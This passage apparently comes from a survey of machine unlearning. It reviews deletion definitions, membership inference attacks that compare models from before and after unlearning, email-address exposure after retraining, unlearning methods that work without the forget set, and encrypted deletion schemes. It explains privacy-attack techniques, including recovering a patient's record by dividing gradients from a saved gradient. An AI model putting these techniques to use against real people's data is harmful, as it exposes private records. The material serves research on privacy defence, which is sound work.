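The attacker, who earns 88,000, asks for their record to be deleted. The deletion lowers the higher group's average, and one colleague moves into that group. If the attacker knows the group sizes, they can calculate that the lower group's total fell from 96,000 to 44,000, so the colleague earns 52,000. Cohen and colleagues found that an attacker can often work out the sizes, because only a whole number of people can change groups. In their simulations the attack exposed individual records several times per run, but they give no success rate and tested only single numbers split into two groups.

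### What earlier definitions allow and forbid

Cohen and colleagues found that earlier definitions of deletion either permit this kind of attack or forbid ordinary services. Their test cases are an exact sum and a public bulletin board where people can post messages and later remove them.

| Definition | What it requires when Alice deletes her data | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exact unlearning and its approximations | The model matches a retrained one | Permits the attack |
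| Deletion-as-control | The provider's stored data looks as if Alice had never contributed, though other people may have reacted to her | Permits the attack |
| Godin and Lamontagne's definition | Everyone else's view is enough to imitate the provider's stored data | Permits the attack |
| Deletion-as-compliance | The stored data and everything other people see look as if Alice had never contributed | Forbids sums and bulletin boards |
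| Gao and colleagues' definition | Other people cannot tell which of two records Alice deleted | Forbids sums and bulletin boards |
| *Forget Unlearning* | Someone without Alice's record could imitate the next output, even if earlier outputs influenced the requests | Forbids sums and bulletin boards |

The last definition has another weakness because it considers each output separately. Suppose the office first publishes a random number, then publishes that number plus the leaver's salary, wrapping round to zero at a fixed maximum. Each figure looks random by itself, but anyone who has both can find the salary by subtracting the first from the second. The office could expose a remaining colleague's salary in the same way.

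### A definition that protects the people who stay

Cohen and colleagues propose that the outputs after a deletion should reveal nothing about the remaining people beyond what the first output and the deleted records already reveal. Let $A(D)$ be the first output and $y_1,\dots,y_k$ the deleted records. A system is *undeleted-safe* if there is a program $\mathrm{Sim}$ such that, for every dataset and every such list of deletions,

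$$\mathrm{Sim}(A(D),y_1,\dots,y_k) \approx \bigl(A(D),\,A(D,y_1),\,\dots,\,A(D,y_1,\dots,y_k)\bigr).$$

The program is given only the first output and the deleted records, and must produce a convincing copy of the whole sequence of outputs. An exact sum passes because anyone can subtract the deleted salary from the old total. A bulletin board also passes because anyone can cross out the deleted post. The exact median fails because knowing that the median was 50,000 and that someone earning 80,000 left is not enough to work out that the new median is 41,000. Stricter versions of the test let the attacker use outside knowledge and choose whose records to control and delete as the outputs appear.

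The definition also permits some machine learning. If a model depends only on a few totals, the provider can add noise to those totals once and subtract each deleted record from them, and the error does not grow with the number of deletions. Similarly, the provider can approximate a median salary from noisy counts of how many people fall in each salary range. For functions that do not meet the definition, Cohen and colleagues suggest stating exactly what extra information the system may leak, and preferably limiting that leak with differential privacy.

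Cohen and colleagues' approach protects only the people whose data stays. Suppose an office publishes a total salary figure with noise added, then subtracts a departing employee's exact salary from it. Anyone who compares the two figures can recover that salary, because both contain the same noise. Cohen and colleagues accept this because people can weigh the risk before requesting deletion, but a patient who asks a hospital to delete their records might not know about it. They also give no method for large neural networks, where retraining processes everyone else's records again.

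*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) requires protection both for people who delete their data and for people whose data stays. After a deletion, later outputs must follow the same distribution as if the record had never existed, and the whole sequence of outputs must be differentially private. For sums, histograms and some clustering methods, the paper meets both requirements with essentially no more error than privacy alone requires. But when the task is to count the different values in a dataset, meeting both forces large errors, even on easy data that privacy alone could handle accurately.

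### Recognising retained records in image models

Deleting some records from a neural network's training data can make it easier to tell that a retained record was used in training. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, removed the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that were easiest to identify as training data and retrained the network. At a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 images not used in training, their attack identified 0.1 per cent of the other 45,000 images as training data before the removal and 0.6 per cent afterwards. Removing 5,000 random images instead barely changed the detection rate.

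The proposed explanation is that very unusual images had masked slightly less unusual ones. This could matter in practice because the people who feel most exposed may be the most likely to ask for deletion.

That attack used one model at a time. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker access to the model from both before and after a deletion, as someone might have if they requested the deletion and checked that it worked. For each image, the attacker measures how much the model's confidence in the correct category changed. The networks had memorised their training images, so their confidence hardly changed for retained images and changed more for images outside the training set. The attacker uses shadow models to learn what each kind of change typically looks like.

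The attacker had 5 per cent of the training data removed, and the provider retrained the model. The table shows how often the attacker correctly classified images as retained or never seen, from a set split evenly between the two.

| Data | Network | Original model alone | Unlearned model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ALLCNN | 82 per cent | 83 per cent | 91 per cent |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 84 per cent | 86 per cent | 94 per cent |
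| House numbers | ALLCNN | 69 per cent | 70 per cent | 82 per cent |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 70 per cent | 70 per cent | 82 per cent |

The attack was weaker against gradient ascent and two other approximate methods, but it still beat the attacks on a single model.

Most of the exposure existed before anyone requested a deletion, and using both models improved on the better single-model result by 8 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain may have little to do with deletion, because two models trained separately on identical data also tend to agree on images they have memorised and differ on new ones. Xue and colleagues report no comparison with a model retrained on the full dataset, so an ordinary update might help the attacker almost as much.

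TC-UMIA, the three-way attack by Fu and colleagues, also identifies retained records. One version uses the difference and sum of the two models' probabilities for the correct category. The difference helps identify deleted records, and the sum helps separate retained records from those never used. They tested the attack on four image collections with the five unlearning methods described earlier, and on two text collections with three methods, including NPO.

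On TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 categories, ordinary membership inference identified 70 to 72 per cent of retained images from the original model and 79 to 86 per cent from the unlearned one. TC-UMIA identified 89 to 95 per cent using both models. Fu and colleagues reported a gain of up to 22.7 per cent over the best single-model attack, but that figure matches the gain over the attack on the original model. Over the stronger attack, on the unlearned model, the largest gain was 12.5 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, the gain was between 0.1 and about 5 points.

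These percentages ignore false alarms, so an attack that called every image "retained" would score 100. With false alarms limited to 5 per cent, the results after retraining varied widely:

| Data | Retained images TC-UMIA detected | Network's accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | Almost 100 per cent | 13 per cent |
| CIFAR-100 | 44 per cent | 31 per cent |
| CINIC-10 | 13 per cent | 62 per cent |

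The attack worked best on networks that had memorised their training images and learned little else. A company would have no reason to deploy such networks. On the small language model Pythia-70m, the attack detected 27 per cent of retained sentences and 10 per cent of retained news documents under the same limit.

Averages can hide what happens to individuals. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tailored their attack to each record. After unlearning with SCRUB or a pruning method, leakage increased for more than half of the retained training records.

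### Email addresses in a language model

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the patient's chatbot. They inserted real email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on that text. They then gave the model 25,000 prompts, collected the addresses it produced, removed those addresses from the data and fine-tuned the base model again on the remaining data.

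The new model no longer produced the removed addresses, but it produced others that the first model had not. Borkar and colleagues repeated the cycle until the same prompts yielded no new addresses, which took four rounds. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

The study tested whether retraining alone could explain why new email addresses were exposed after a removal. Five new models, fine-tuned without removing anything, all revealed fewer distinct addresses than the models fine-tuned after a removal. The newly exposed addresses had already been relatively predictable to the first model, so they were probably close to being memorised. The study covers only email addresses and removal by retraining, not approximate unlearning.

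### What the defences cost

The table compares defences against the two attacks that use both models. Xue and colleagues' scores are the percentage of images classified correctly, where guessing gives 50. Fu and colleagues' scores are F1 for retained records, where guessing gives about 33.

| Defence | Test | Attack score | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping training after 10 passes | Xue and colleagues, house numbers, ALLCNN | Fell from 82 to 63 | Fell from 92 to 88 per cent |
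| Stopping training after 10 passes | Xue and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ALLCNN | Fell from 91 to 81 | Fell from 79 to 64 per cent |
| Differential privacy | Xue and colleagues, both datasets | Fell to between 51 and 53 | Fell by 33 to 43 percentage points |
| Publishing only the category | Fu and colleagues, CINIC-10 | Fell from 78 to 67 | Unchanged at 56 per cent |
| Dropout | Fu and colleagues, CINIC-10 | Fell from 78 to 59 | Fell from 56 to 55 per cent |
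| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 5$ | Fu and colleagues, CINIC-10 | Fell from 78 to 13 | Fell from 56 to 47 per cent |

Xue and colleagues conclude that stopping training early does not balance privacy and accuracy well. That is true of CIFAR-10, but on the house-number dataset it removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing and lowered accuracy by about four points. Dropout lowered accuracy even less on CINIC-10. Both defences reduce memorisation, which these attacks exploit.

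### Whether the increase matters to one person

As with deleted records, the value of a positive result depends on how strongly the attacker already suspected the person. An attacker who was 50 per cent sure beforehand would become 83 per cent sure after an attack on one model that is right 83 per cent of the time, and 91 per cent sure after an attack on both models that is right 91 per cent of the time. An attacker who was 1 per cent sure beforehand would become only about 5 and 10 per cent sure, respectively.

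The increase in risk is larger for some people than for others. Carlini and colleagues raised the accuracy of membership inference on one image from 66 to 81 per cent by removing ten chosen images from the training set. For randomly chosen targets, removing the 25 most influential images raised accuracy only from 67 to 71 per cent on average. They could choose which images to remove because they had the whole training set, which an outside attacker normally wouldn't have.

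Membership in a clinic's dataset can be revealing in itself, but learning that a chatbot was trained on a public post from the support group adds little to what the post already says. Another member would suffer more direct harm if deleting the patient's texts caused the chatbot to give out that member's email address. Borkar and colleagues showed that this can happen in a small fine-tuned model, but they did not test a model the size of a commercial chatbot or the removal of one person's texts.

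## Unlearning without the forget set

Keeping or resubmitting the patient's texts creates a risk, so several researchers have tried to unlearn without them. Some delete the texts at once and use a substitute, such as a saved gradient or synthetic images. Others ask the user only for a name and have the language model write the forget set. Both approaches still change the model, so neither stops an attacker who compares it with an earlier version.

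### Subtracting everyone else's gradient

RELOAD, by Newatia and colleagues, lets a provider delete a record as soon as someone asks, provided that it saved the gradient of the total loss on all its training data when training ended. The total loss is a sum over records, so its gradient is too, and the provider can find the forget set's share by subtraction:

$$\nabla_\theta L(F) = \nabla_\theta L(D) - \nabla_\theta L(R).$$

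Suppose a clinic's model has one parameter, and the gradients of its five records are 3, −1, −4, 0.5 and 2. The clinic saves only their sum, 0.5. When the fifth patient leaves, the clinic deletes that patient's record and computes the sum of the other four gradients, which is −1.5. Subtracting this from the saved sum gives 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2, the gradient of the deleted record.

The provider then changes the model in three stages:

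1. It takes one step of gradient ascent with the result of the subtraction.
2. It resets the parameters most closely tied to the forget set. For each parameter $k$, it divides the size of the forget set's gradient by the size of the total gradient, adding a small constant $\epsilon$ to both:

$$KV_k = \frac{|\nabla_{\theta_k} L(F)| + \epsilon}{|\nabla_{\theta_k} L(D)| + \epsilon}.$$

3. It trains the model on the retain set until the loss stops improving.

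Newatia and colleagues interpret a low value of $KV_k$ as a sign that the parameter already fits the forget set especially well. In their standard unlearning tests on images, they reset the tenth of the parameters with the lowest values. They take only one ascent step because the saved gradient describes the original parameters and is out of date once they change. One step does little by itself. In a test where a network had to forget the digit 8, the network still recognised an 8 after the ascent step and stopped doing so only after the reset.

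In a test of forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-100, RELOAD's accuracy on the forgotten images came within 0.3 percentage points of a retrained network's. Gradient ascent and SCRUB, which both use the forget set, were off by about 19 points. On CIFAR-10, continuing to train on the retain set, which needs no saved gradient, came slightly closer than RELOAD (1.5 points compared with 1.8). Both took roughly a quarter of the time needed to retrain, but RELOAD more closely matched the retrained network's resistance to membership inference.

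RELOAD can also help when the provider finds only some of the records. In one test, it corrected a network trained on 100 tampered images although the provider had identified only ten of them. This may not help a patient whose provider finds one text out of six, because all the tampered images contained the same pattern, whereas a data broker's summary may share few words with the original post. Correcting the network also reduced its accuracy by about 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100.

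The saved gradient takes up as much space as the model, though storing it at half the precision made no difference to the results. The subtraction requires the entire retain set, which is a bigger burden. The provider must keep everyone else's records to delete the patient's quickly, and a developer that has discarded its training data cannot use RELOAD in this form. The provider also has to recompute the total gradient over all its data whenever it trains the model further.

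### What the saved gradient can reveal

Newatia and colleagues require only that recovering a record from the saved gradient be difficult in practice. They argue that it is, because known attacks either require the attacker to know how many records contributed to a gradient or rely on no two records sharing a category. They add that the images these attacks recover are mostly unrecognisable.

These obstacles protect the total, which mixes all the records together, but RELOAD begins by separating out the forget set's part. If only the patient has asked for deletion and has one record, the subtraction gives the gradient of that record alone. The attacker then knows there is only one record, and no other record can share its category.

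For some models, this gradient contains the whole record. Suppose each neuron in the first layer of the clinic's model multiplies the features $x$ by weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$. If $\delta$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron's total, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \delta x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta.$$

Dividing the gradients for the weights by the gradient for the constant gives $x$. For a patient aged 41 with epilepsy (recorded as 1) and two seizures, a $\delta$ of −0.1 produces gradients of −4.1, −0.1 and −0.2 for the weights and −0.1 for the constant. Dividing the first three by the last returns 41, 1 and 2. The attacker only needs to find a neuron whose $\delta$ is not zero, and doesn't have to guess any values.

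This shortcut doesn't work on most image networks, so the attacker would have to search for an image with a matching gradient, as Hu and colleagues did with the difference between two models. The search should be easier than theirs because the subtraction gives the gradient itself, which real unlearning blurs. In a language model, the gradient could also reveal which words the patient's post contained, though not their order, much as the changed embedding rows did in *TRACE*.

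Rounding errors would make the result less accurate, and so would network designs in which the calculation for one record depends on the others in its batch. The attacker also needs the original model, the saved gradient and the retain set, but the provider has to keep all three until it runs RELOAD. Deleting the text therefore protects the patient from a support agent who opens files or a thief who copies only the database, but perhaps not from an engineer or intruder with access to all three. Song and colleagues want deletion to be irreversible before unlearning starts, and a provider that can recalculate the record has not achieved that.

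Waiting for more requests would help here, because after 1,000 deletions the subtraction gives the sum of 1,000 people's gradients. But an intruder could still isolate the patient's gradient with a backup of the retain set from a day when only the patient had left.

### Replacing a category with synthetic images

GFOES, by Song and colleagues, makes an image classifier forget a whole category, such as cats. It needs the category's label and as little as 5 per cent of the retained data, but no forget set or saved gradient.

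A second network, the *generator*, turns random noise into images labelled "cat". Its training favours images that the original classifier would not classify as cats, as long as a short round of training on them does little harm to the other categories. The provider then trains the classifier in large steps on these images and some retained ones, so that it learns to associate "cat" with meaningless patterns. A gentler round of training on the retained images repairs some of the damage.

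Accuracy on the forgotten categories fell to zero in every test. When the classifier had to forget one CIFAR-10 category and the provider had 5 per cent of the data, accuracy on the other categories fell from 90.2 to 86.4 per cent. Unlearning one category took about ten minutes, and retraining took three hours. Without the synthetic images, the same two rounds of training on retained images still left 11 per cent accuracy on the forgotten category. GFOES also beat several methods that normally require the forget set, but Song and colleagues gave those methods random noise instead, so the comparison doesn't show how they perform with real data.

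GFOES can't remove one person's record from a larger category. If the clinic's classifier sorts patients into those with and without epilepsy, the provider could make it forget the whole epilepsy category, but not this one patient. The method would suit a face-recognition system in which each person is a category, but not a chatbot, where the patient's post has no category.

### Having the language model write the forget set

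A language model can describe what it has learned, so the provider can also use the model's own output as a substitute for the missing texts. In RWKU, Jin and colleagues give the provider the original model and a target, such as "Stephen King", usually with a short description to avoid confusion, but no forget set or retain set. They had the model write passages about the target, then applied ordinary unlearning methods to those passages.

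The benchmark's targets are 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia. It tests each unlearned model with questions, incomplete sentences and attempts to trick it into answering, and checks whether the model retains related knowledge. After forgetting Stephen King, a model should no longer know who wrote *The Shining* but should still know who played Jack Torrance in the film. The main score is *ROUGE*, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer.

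On LLaMA3-8B, gradient ascent on the model's own passages reduced this score from 80 to 42 per cent for the targets and from 91 to 79 per cent for related knowledge. Using Wikipedia text about the targets reduced the target score about as much, to 41 per cent, but reduced the score for related knowledge further, to 68 per cent. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model's own text is closer to what it has memorised and contains less irrelevant material.

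Although the model forgot the answers, genuine passages about the target remained familiar to it. Its loss on them rose only from 227 to 259 after it unlearned its own text. Unlearning the Wikipedia text raised that loss to 1,641, but also more than tripled the loss on unrelated passages. An attacker with the patient's original post might therefore still be able to tell that the developer had trained on it, even if the chatbot no longer answered questions about the patient.

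Jin and colleagues also found that gradient ascent began to ruin the model when it had to forget 30 people at once. RELOAD's version for language models, which unlearns text the model writes in response to questions naming the target, has a similar limit. It worked for two of TOFU's invented authors. With ten or twenty, the model still forgot them, but its overall usefulness fell by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Providers that save up requests would need a method that can handle far larger batches.

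### Repeated questions and a memory graph

A single question often brings out only part of what a model knows. MAGE, by Li and colleagues, therefore asks repeatedly and uses each answer to decide what to ask next:

1. The provider asks the model ten times to write short statements about the person. Software extracts the names, dates and events from each answer and calculates the share of answers that mention each item.
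2. It keeps the items above a threshold and asks how each one relates to the person, which brings up further items. The result is a *memory graph*, in which each link has a weight that measures how often one item brought up the other.
3. Software follows random paths through the graph, favouring strong links but also places it has visited less often.
4. For each link on a path, the model writes one sentence connecting the two items and turns it into a question and answer about the person.
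5. The model also writes questions about neighbouring items that do not involve the person, which the provider can use to protect that knowledge.

In Li and colleagues' example, the forget question is which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014, and the answer is Taylor Swift. The provider then applies a standard unlearning method that lowers the probability of that answer.

Suppose the provider asks the chatbot about the patient ten times, and epilepsy appears in eight answers, the support group in five, a hospital in two and migraine in one. At the 30 per cent threshold that Li and colleagues used for TOFU, the graph keeps only epilepsy and the support group. A question about how epilepsy relates to the patient may then bring up the drug and the year. The threshold removes the migraine, which the model probably made up, but also the hospital, which may be real, so the chatbot could go on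 naming the hospital in about one answer in five.

The next table shows Li and colleagues' ROUGE scores for LLaMA2-7B on eight celebrities. A good forget set lowers the score for the celebrity and keeps it high for related knowledge.

| Source of the forget set | Gradient ascent: celebrity | Gradient ascent: related knowledge | NPO: celebrity | NPO: related knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
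| RWKU's questions, written by GPT-4 from Wikipedia | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| ELUDe, another set written from Wikipedia | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| DirectQA, which asks the model directly for questions and answers | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| MAGE | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

MAGE removed more knowledge than the sets based on Wikipedia did, without using any outside text. Its strongest result came with NPO, which cut knowledge of the celebrities by about half but also cut related knowledge by about two-fifths. Much of the forgetting was therefore not specific to the celebrities. The model's score on a general trivia test also fell from 0.41 to 0.17. Gradient ascent did much less damage to related knowledge, but the model still gave most of the answers about the celebrities.

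### From celebrities to private people

Famous people are the easiest targets for this approach because a model's training data mentions them thousands of times, so the model can generate plenty of text to unlearn from a name alone. Jin and colleagues found that three models recalled passages from less popular Wikipedia pages less well than passages about the 200 celebrities in their study. The patient, with six texts and no Wikipedia page, would be even harder to unlearn this way.

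TOFU's invented authors are a closer comparison, since a model's information about them comes only from a few questions used in fine-tuning. MAGE needed about 88 rounds of questions to explore the model's information about a celebrity but only 14 for an invented author. Li and colleagues used unlearning to remove two of these authors from the model and compared MAGE with the true forget set, the exact questions and answers used in training. Lower numbers mean more forgetting in the first two columns of scores, and higher numbers are better in the last.

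| Forget set | Method | Probability of the true answer | ROUGE | Overall usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No unlearning | 0.995 | 0.949 | 0.628 |
| True forget set | NPO | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.295 |
| MAGE | NPO | 0.073 | 0.249 | 0.395 |
| DirectQA | NPO | 0.439 | 0.493 | 0.574 |
| True forget set | Gradient ascent | 0.035 | 0.071 | 0.331 |
| MAGE | Gradient ascent | 0.149 | 0.450 | 0.516 |
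| DirectQA | Gradient ascent | 0.426 | 0.452 | 0.578 |

After NPO with MAGE, the model still reproduced about a quarter of the words in the true answers, compared with 3 per cent when the provider had the true forget set. Some of those words are harmless, such as the author's name repeated from the question, but unlearning with the true forget set removed them too. On a smaller model with 1 billion parameters, NPO with MAGE reduced ROUGE only from 0.65 to 0.63. Li and colleagues describe their results as comparable to those with outside data. That is fair for the celebrities but overstates the results for the invented authors.

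The details for one author help explain the difference. MAGE found his birthplace, birth year, genre, literary prize and some of his books. It missed his gender and his parents' occupations, and it added a wrong birth year and several books that did not exist. Li and colleagues attribute the omissions to those facts not being tied to a named thing. Some of the patient's secrets could also be of this kind, such as not having told their employer about the diagnosis.

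Even TOFU may make the task look easier than it would be for the patient. Before unlearning, the model had learned the true answers about TOFU's fictitious authors almost perfectly, giving them an average probability above 0.99. A chatbot may have memorized a private person's history only weakly, and repeat it only when a question contains a phrase from the original post, so questions based on the name alone would miss it. The chatbot may also have learned to refuse questions about private individuals, in which case the provider would collect refusals while the diagnosis remained in the parameters.

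### Asking the model to forget too little or too much

If the patient lists the facts instead, the list may not match what the model has learned. Kim and colleagues measured what happens then. They chose 20 of TOFU's 200 authors and split 15 questions about each into three groups of five:

- facts the model had learned and the user asked it to forget;
- facts the model had learned but the user left out;
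- facts the model had never learned but the user included.

They trained LLaMA2-7B on the first two groups and on everything about the other 180 authors. They then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent, once with a forget set containing only the first group and once with the never-learned facts added. The table shows the average probability the model gave to the true answers.

| Facts | Before unlearning | Forget set of learned facts | Forget set with never-learned facts added |
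|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but left out | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About the other 180 authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Unlearning made the facts that the user left out less likely, but it lowered the probability of facts about authors nobody had asked to forget almost as much. The decline was part of the general damage to the model. This result suggests that if the patient asked a provider to remove the diagnosis but forgot to mention the drug, the chatbot would retain the drug about as well as unrelated facts.

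Adding facts that the model had never learned hardly improved the forgetting of the requested facts, but it did much more damage to everything else. To explain this, Kim and colleagues estimate how one step of gradient ascent on a forget set $F$ changes the loss on other data $B$:

$$L_B(\theta') - L_B(\theta) \approx \eta\,\langle g_F, g_B\rangle.$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. The loss on $B$ rises most when the two gradients are large and point in similar directions. The gradient for facts the model had never learned overlapped much more with the gradient for other authors than the gradient for facts it had learned, which overlapped little.

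The earlier example shows part of the reason. The model gave "epilepsy" a probability of 0.9, and the derivative for that word's score was −0.1. If the patient also lists a sister's name that the model has never seen, and the model gives it a probability of 0.01, the derivative is −0.99. The push is about ten times as strong even though there is nothing to remove, so it mostly disturbs parameters that serve other purposes.

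The second forget set was also twice as large as the first, and Kim and colleagues did not test a set enlarged with other facts the model had learned. Some of the extra damage could therefore come from the second set's size, though the gradients suggest that the unfamiliar facts caused most of it. A patient who submits a short list leaves facts in the model, but making the list thorough may damage the model and reveal to the provider facts it never had.

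### Getting the model to list what it knows

Kim and colleagues' method, *CONFS*, has the model produce the list. In the first stage, *confession*, the provider prompts it five times for information about a person. Another language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, splits each answer into single facts of the form subject, relation and object, such as "the patient, diagnosis, epilepsy", and looks for facts with missing details. In *reconfession*, the provider asks the original model for those details, such as the year of the diagnosis, and accepts "unknown" as an answer.

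GPT-4o then turns each fact into one or two questions. To filter out guesses, the provider has the original model answer each question five times and uses another program to estimate the probability that each new answer contradicts the first. The provider drops the fact if the average probability is 70 per cent or more.

*CONFS* comes fairly close to the results of unlearning with the true forget set, though which one forgets more depends on the measure. When gradient ascent was used to unlearn 20 TOFU authors, *CONFS* reduced ROUGE on the forgotten answers from 0.98 to 0.37, while the true forget set reduced it to 0.54. *CONFS* also preserved more knowledge of other authors. However, the true forget set lowered the probability of the true answers further, to 0.30 compared with 0.37 for *CONFS*. With NPO, the gap in probability was wider, at 0.32 compared with 0.44.

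The lists themselves were far from accurate. Kim and colleagues compared the facts in each list with those the model had actually learned from its training data:

| Way of making the list | Share of facts outside the true forget set | Rise in loss on other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 91 per cent | 3.53 |
| RWKU's method | 68 per cent | 0.31 |
| *CONFS* | 54 per cent | 0.11 |

More than half of what even *CONFS* collected was therefore not in the original data. This seems to conflict with a test by Li and colleagues, who replaced more and more of the correct questions in MAGE's forget sets with incorrect ones. They found that the results barely changed, even when all the questions were incorrect.

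The two findings are consistent if what matters is whether the model would give an answer, not whether the answer is true. Li and colleagues' false statements came from the model, so it presumably already assigned them a fairly high probability. Kim and colleagues' damaging facts came from outside and were new to the model. *CONFS* keeps false answers that the model gives consistently, because other users would get them too. If the chatbot always says falsely that the patient has a brain tumour, the patient will want that removed as well.

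### The generated list is also personal data

If the model generates the forget set, the patient doesn't have to collect and upload it. The provider can also store the set for less time. If it runs unlearning once a quarter, it can keep only the patient's name in the queue and generate the set just before using it. At the breach rate of 2 per cent a year assumed earlier, storing the set for three days instead of three months cuts the chance of theft from 0.5 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. This advantage disappears if the provider keeps the set for testing, which it has a reason to do because the model can't generate the set again after forgetting the patient.

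While the list exists, it may reveal more than anything the patient would have sent. A patient who had seen only the diagnosis in the chatbot's answers would have reported only that, but repeated questioning could add the hospital, the drug and the sister's condition, under the patient's name and in a form anyone can read. MAGE also generates questions about people and things connected to the target. For a singer, these might be about other singers, but for the patient they could be about relatives or other members of the support group who made no request.

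Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reveal sensitive information, but argue that it reveals only what the model has already memorised. The model could already output that information, but a fact that appears in one answer out of fifty is hard to find unless someone asks repeatedly and records the answers. The list may also contain false statements about the patient, presented as facts, and an employee who opened it could not tell which statements were true.

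Some methods share the material with another company. In *CONFS*, GPT-4o receives all the model's output about the person. RELOAD's version for language models sends the model's answers through Anthropic's API to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which writes prompts to draw out more. Newatia and colleagues concede that this version offers weaker privacy, but the reason they give is that the provider has to know which subject it is removing. If the subject were the patient, the outside company could receive the diagnosis too. A provider could avoid this by running an open model itself. Kim and colleagues found that open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters produced lists nearly as good as GPT-4o's. MAGE also avoids sharing, because it uses only the model undergoing unlearning.

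### When several people share the name

A name can also be too little to identify the right person. "Stephen King" brings up the novelist because he is by far the most famous person with that name. If the patient shares a name with a professional footballer, the model's answers may be mostly about football. MAGE keeps whatever appears most often in those answers, so its threshold could discard the epilepsy as noise. The provider would then damage the chatbot's knowledge of the footballer and leave the patient's diagnosis in place.

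If the patient shares a name with other private people, the model may combine them into one person. The list could then contain one stranger's address, another's employer and the patient's illness. The provider couldn't easily tell which details belong to the patient, because it has no original texts to check.

For this reason, both RWKU and MAGE allow a short description. "American singer-songwriter" reveals nothing new about Taylor Swift, but a description that singles out a private person has to contain something private, such as a date of birth, a home town or the nickname they used in the support group. If the chatbot's training data mentions the patient only in posts about epilepsy, the most effective description may be the diagnosis.

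## Hiding the request from the provider, and the need to check requests

The provider learns who wants to be forgotten, and perhaps why, even from a request that contains only a name and a short description. Cryptographers have designed systems that reveal less. An ordinary request reveals what the forget set contains, who sent the request, and that anyone asked for a deletion at all. A system can hide some of these facts and not others, such as the contents but not the sender, or the reverse. To hide that anyone asked for a deletion, people have to send messages that look the same whether or not they want something deleted.

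Hiding deletion requests from the provider can also help to enforce them. A provider may want to ignore or delay these requests because more training data usually makes a better model, but it can't single them out if they look like any other request.

### Decision trees that run on encrypted data

A clinic might rent a server to run a model that predicts which patients will need hospital treatment, but not want the server's owner to read its records. *Oblivious Exact (Un)Learning of Extremely Randomized Trees* (Azogagh, Birba and colleagues, 2026) presents a model designed for this situation. It consists of decision trees, each of which sorts records using a series of questions, such as whether the patient is over 40, until each record reaches an endpoint, or *leaf*. Most training methods choose questions that fit the data, so removing one record can change the questions. In this design the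 questions are random, and the data affects only the leaves, which store counts of how many training records from each category reached them.

If a leaf counts seven patients who needed treatment and four who didn't, deleting one of the seven changes the counts to six and four. The leaf would have had the same counts if that patient had never been in the data, so one subtraction per tree achieves exact unlearning.

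*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The clinic encrypts the record together with an instruction: +1 to train on it, −1 to delete it or 0 to ask only for a prediction. The server finds the right leaf and adds the number to its count, but the leaf's position, the number and the counts stay encrypted. Each update changes the encrypted form of every count in the tree, so the company can't tell which count has a new value.

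In the faster version of the design, training and deletion requests look alike, but prediction requests follow a different procedure. In the slower version, the server performs both an update and a prediction for every request, so all three kinds look alike. To save time, it refreshes the predictions stored in the leaves only after a set number of requests, so a deletion may take a while to affect them.

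Azogagh and colleagues measured the time and storage their method needed on a desktop computer. With 455 breast cancer records of 30 features each, updating one tree took about 0.63 seconds. Deleting one record from a forest of 32 trees would take about 20 seconds if the server updated the trees one after another, and refreshing all the predictions would take another five minutes. Each encrypted record took up almost a megabyte, or half that with compression. The method is fast for the field, since training was up to 2.4 times as fast as for an earlier encrypted forest.

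The design assumes that the company follows the procedure, though it may try to learn from what it receives. A company that broke the procedure could not pick out deletions to ignore, but it could restore an old encrypted copy of the whole model. The clinic also keeps the decryption key, so the company can't read the model's predictions. That suits a clinic that rents a server, but it would not work for the patient's chatbot, because the provider has to run the model for the public and needs to read its output.

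### Deletions hidden among other updates

In federated learning, the data stays with the participants, so a hospital can run gradient ascent on its own computers and send only the resulting model update. But the central server's operator can see which hospital sent an unusual update and can discard it.

*EFU* (Mohammadi, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2025) prevents this with *functional encryption*, in which a key reveals only the result of one agreed calculation. Here that is the sum of all the updates, weighted by how much data each participant has. Suppose three equally large hospitals want to change a parameter by 0.4, −0.5 and 0.3, and the second is unlearning a record. The operator obtains the total, 0.2, but none of the three numbers. Each hospital supplies part of the key, and the key works only for that round and the complete sum, so the operator can't leave out the second hospital's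 update and decrypt the rest.

Encrypting millions of numbers would be slow, so each participant sorts its parameters into 64 groups with similar values and encrypts one representative value per group. This reduces communication by over 90 per cent compared with ordinary federated learning. The participant also sends an unencrypted map of which parameter belongs to which group. The proof that learning and unlearning look alike covers the encrypted values but not the map, which depends on the update and might reveal information about it.

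The operator and the participants can still compare successive versions of the shared model, so Mohammadi and colleagues adjust the unlearning step to look more like ordinary training. In a test with ten participants, two unlearned a tenth of their images. The shared parameters changed by less than 10 per cent of the largest change seen earlier in training, with no visible jump when unlearning began. Those two participants' running times and message sizes didn't stand out either.

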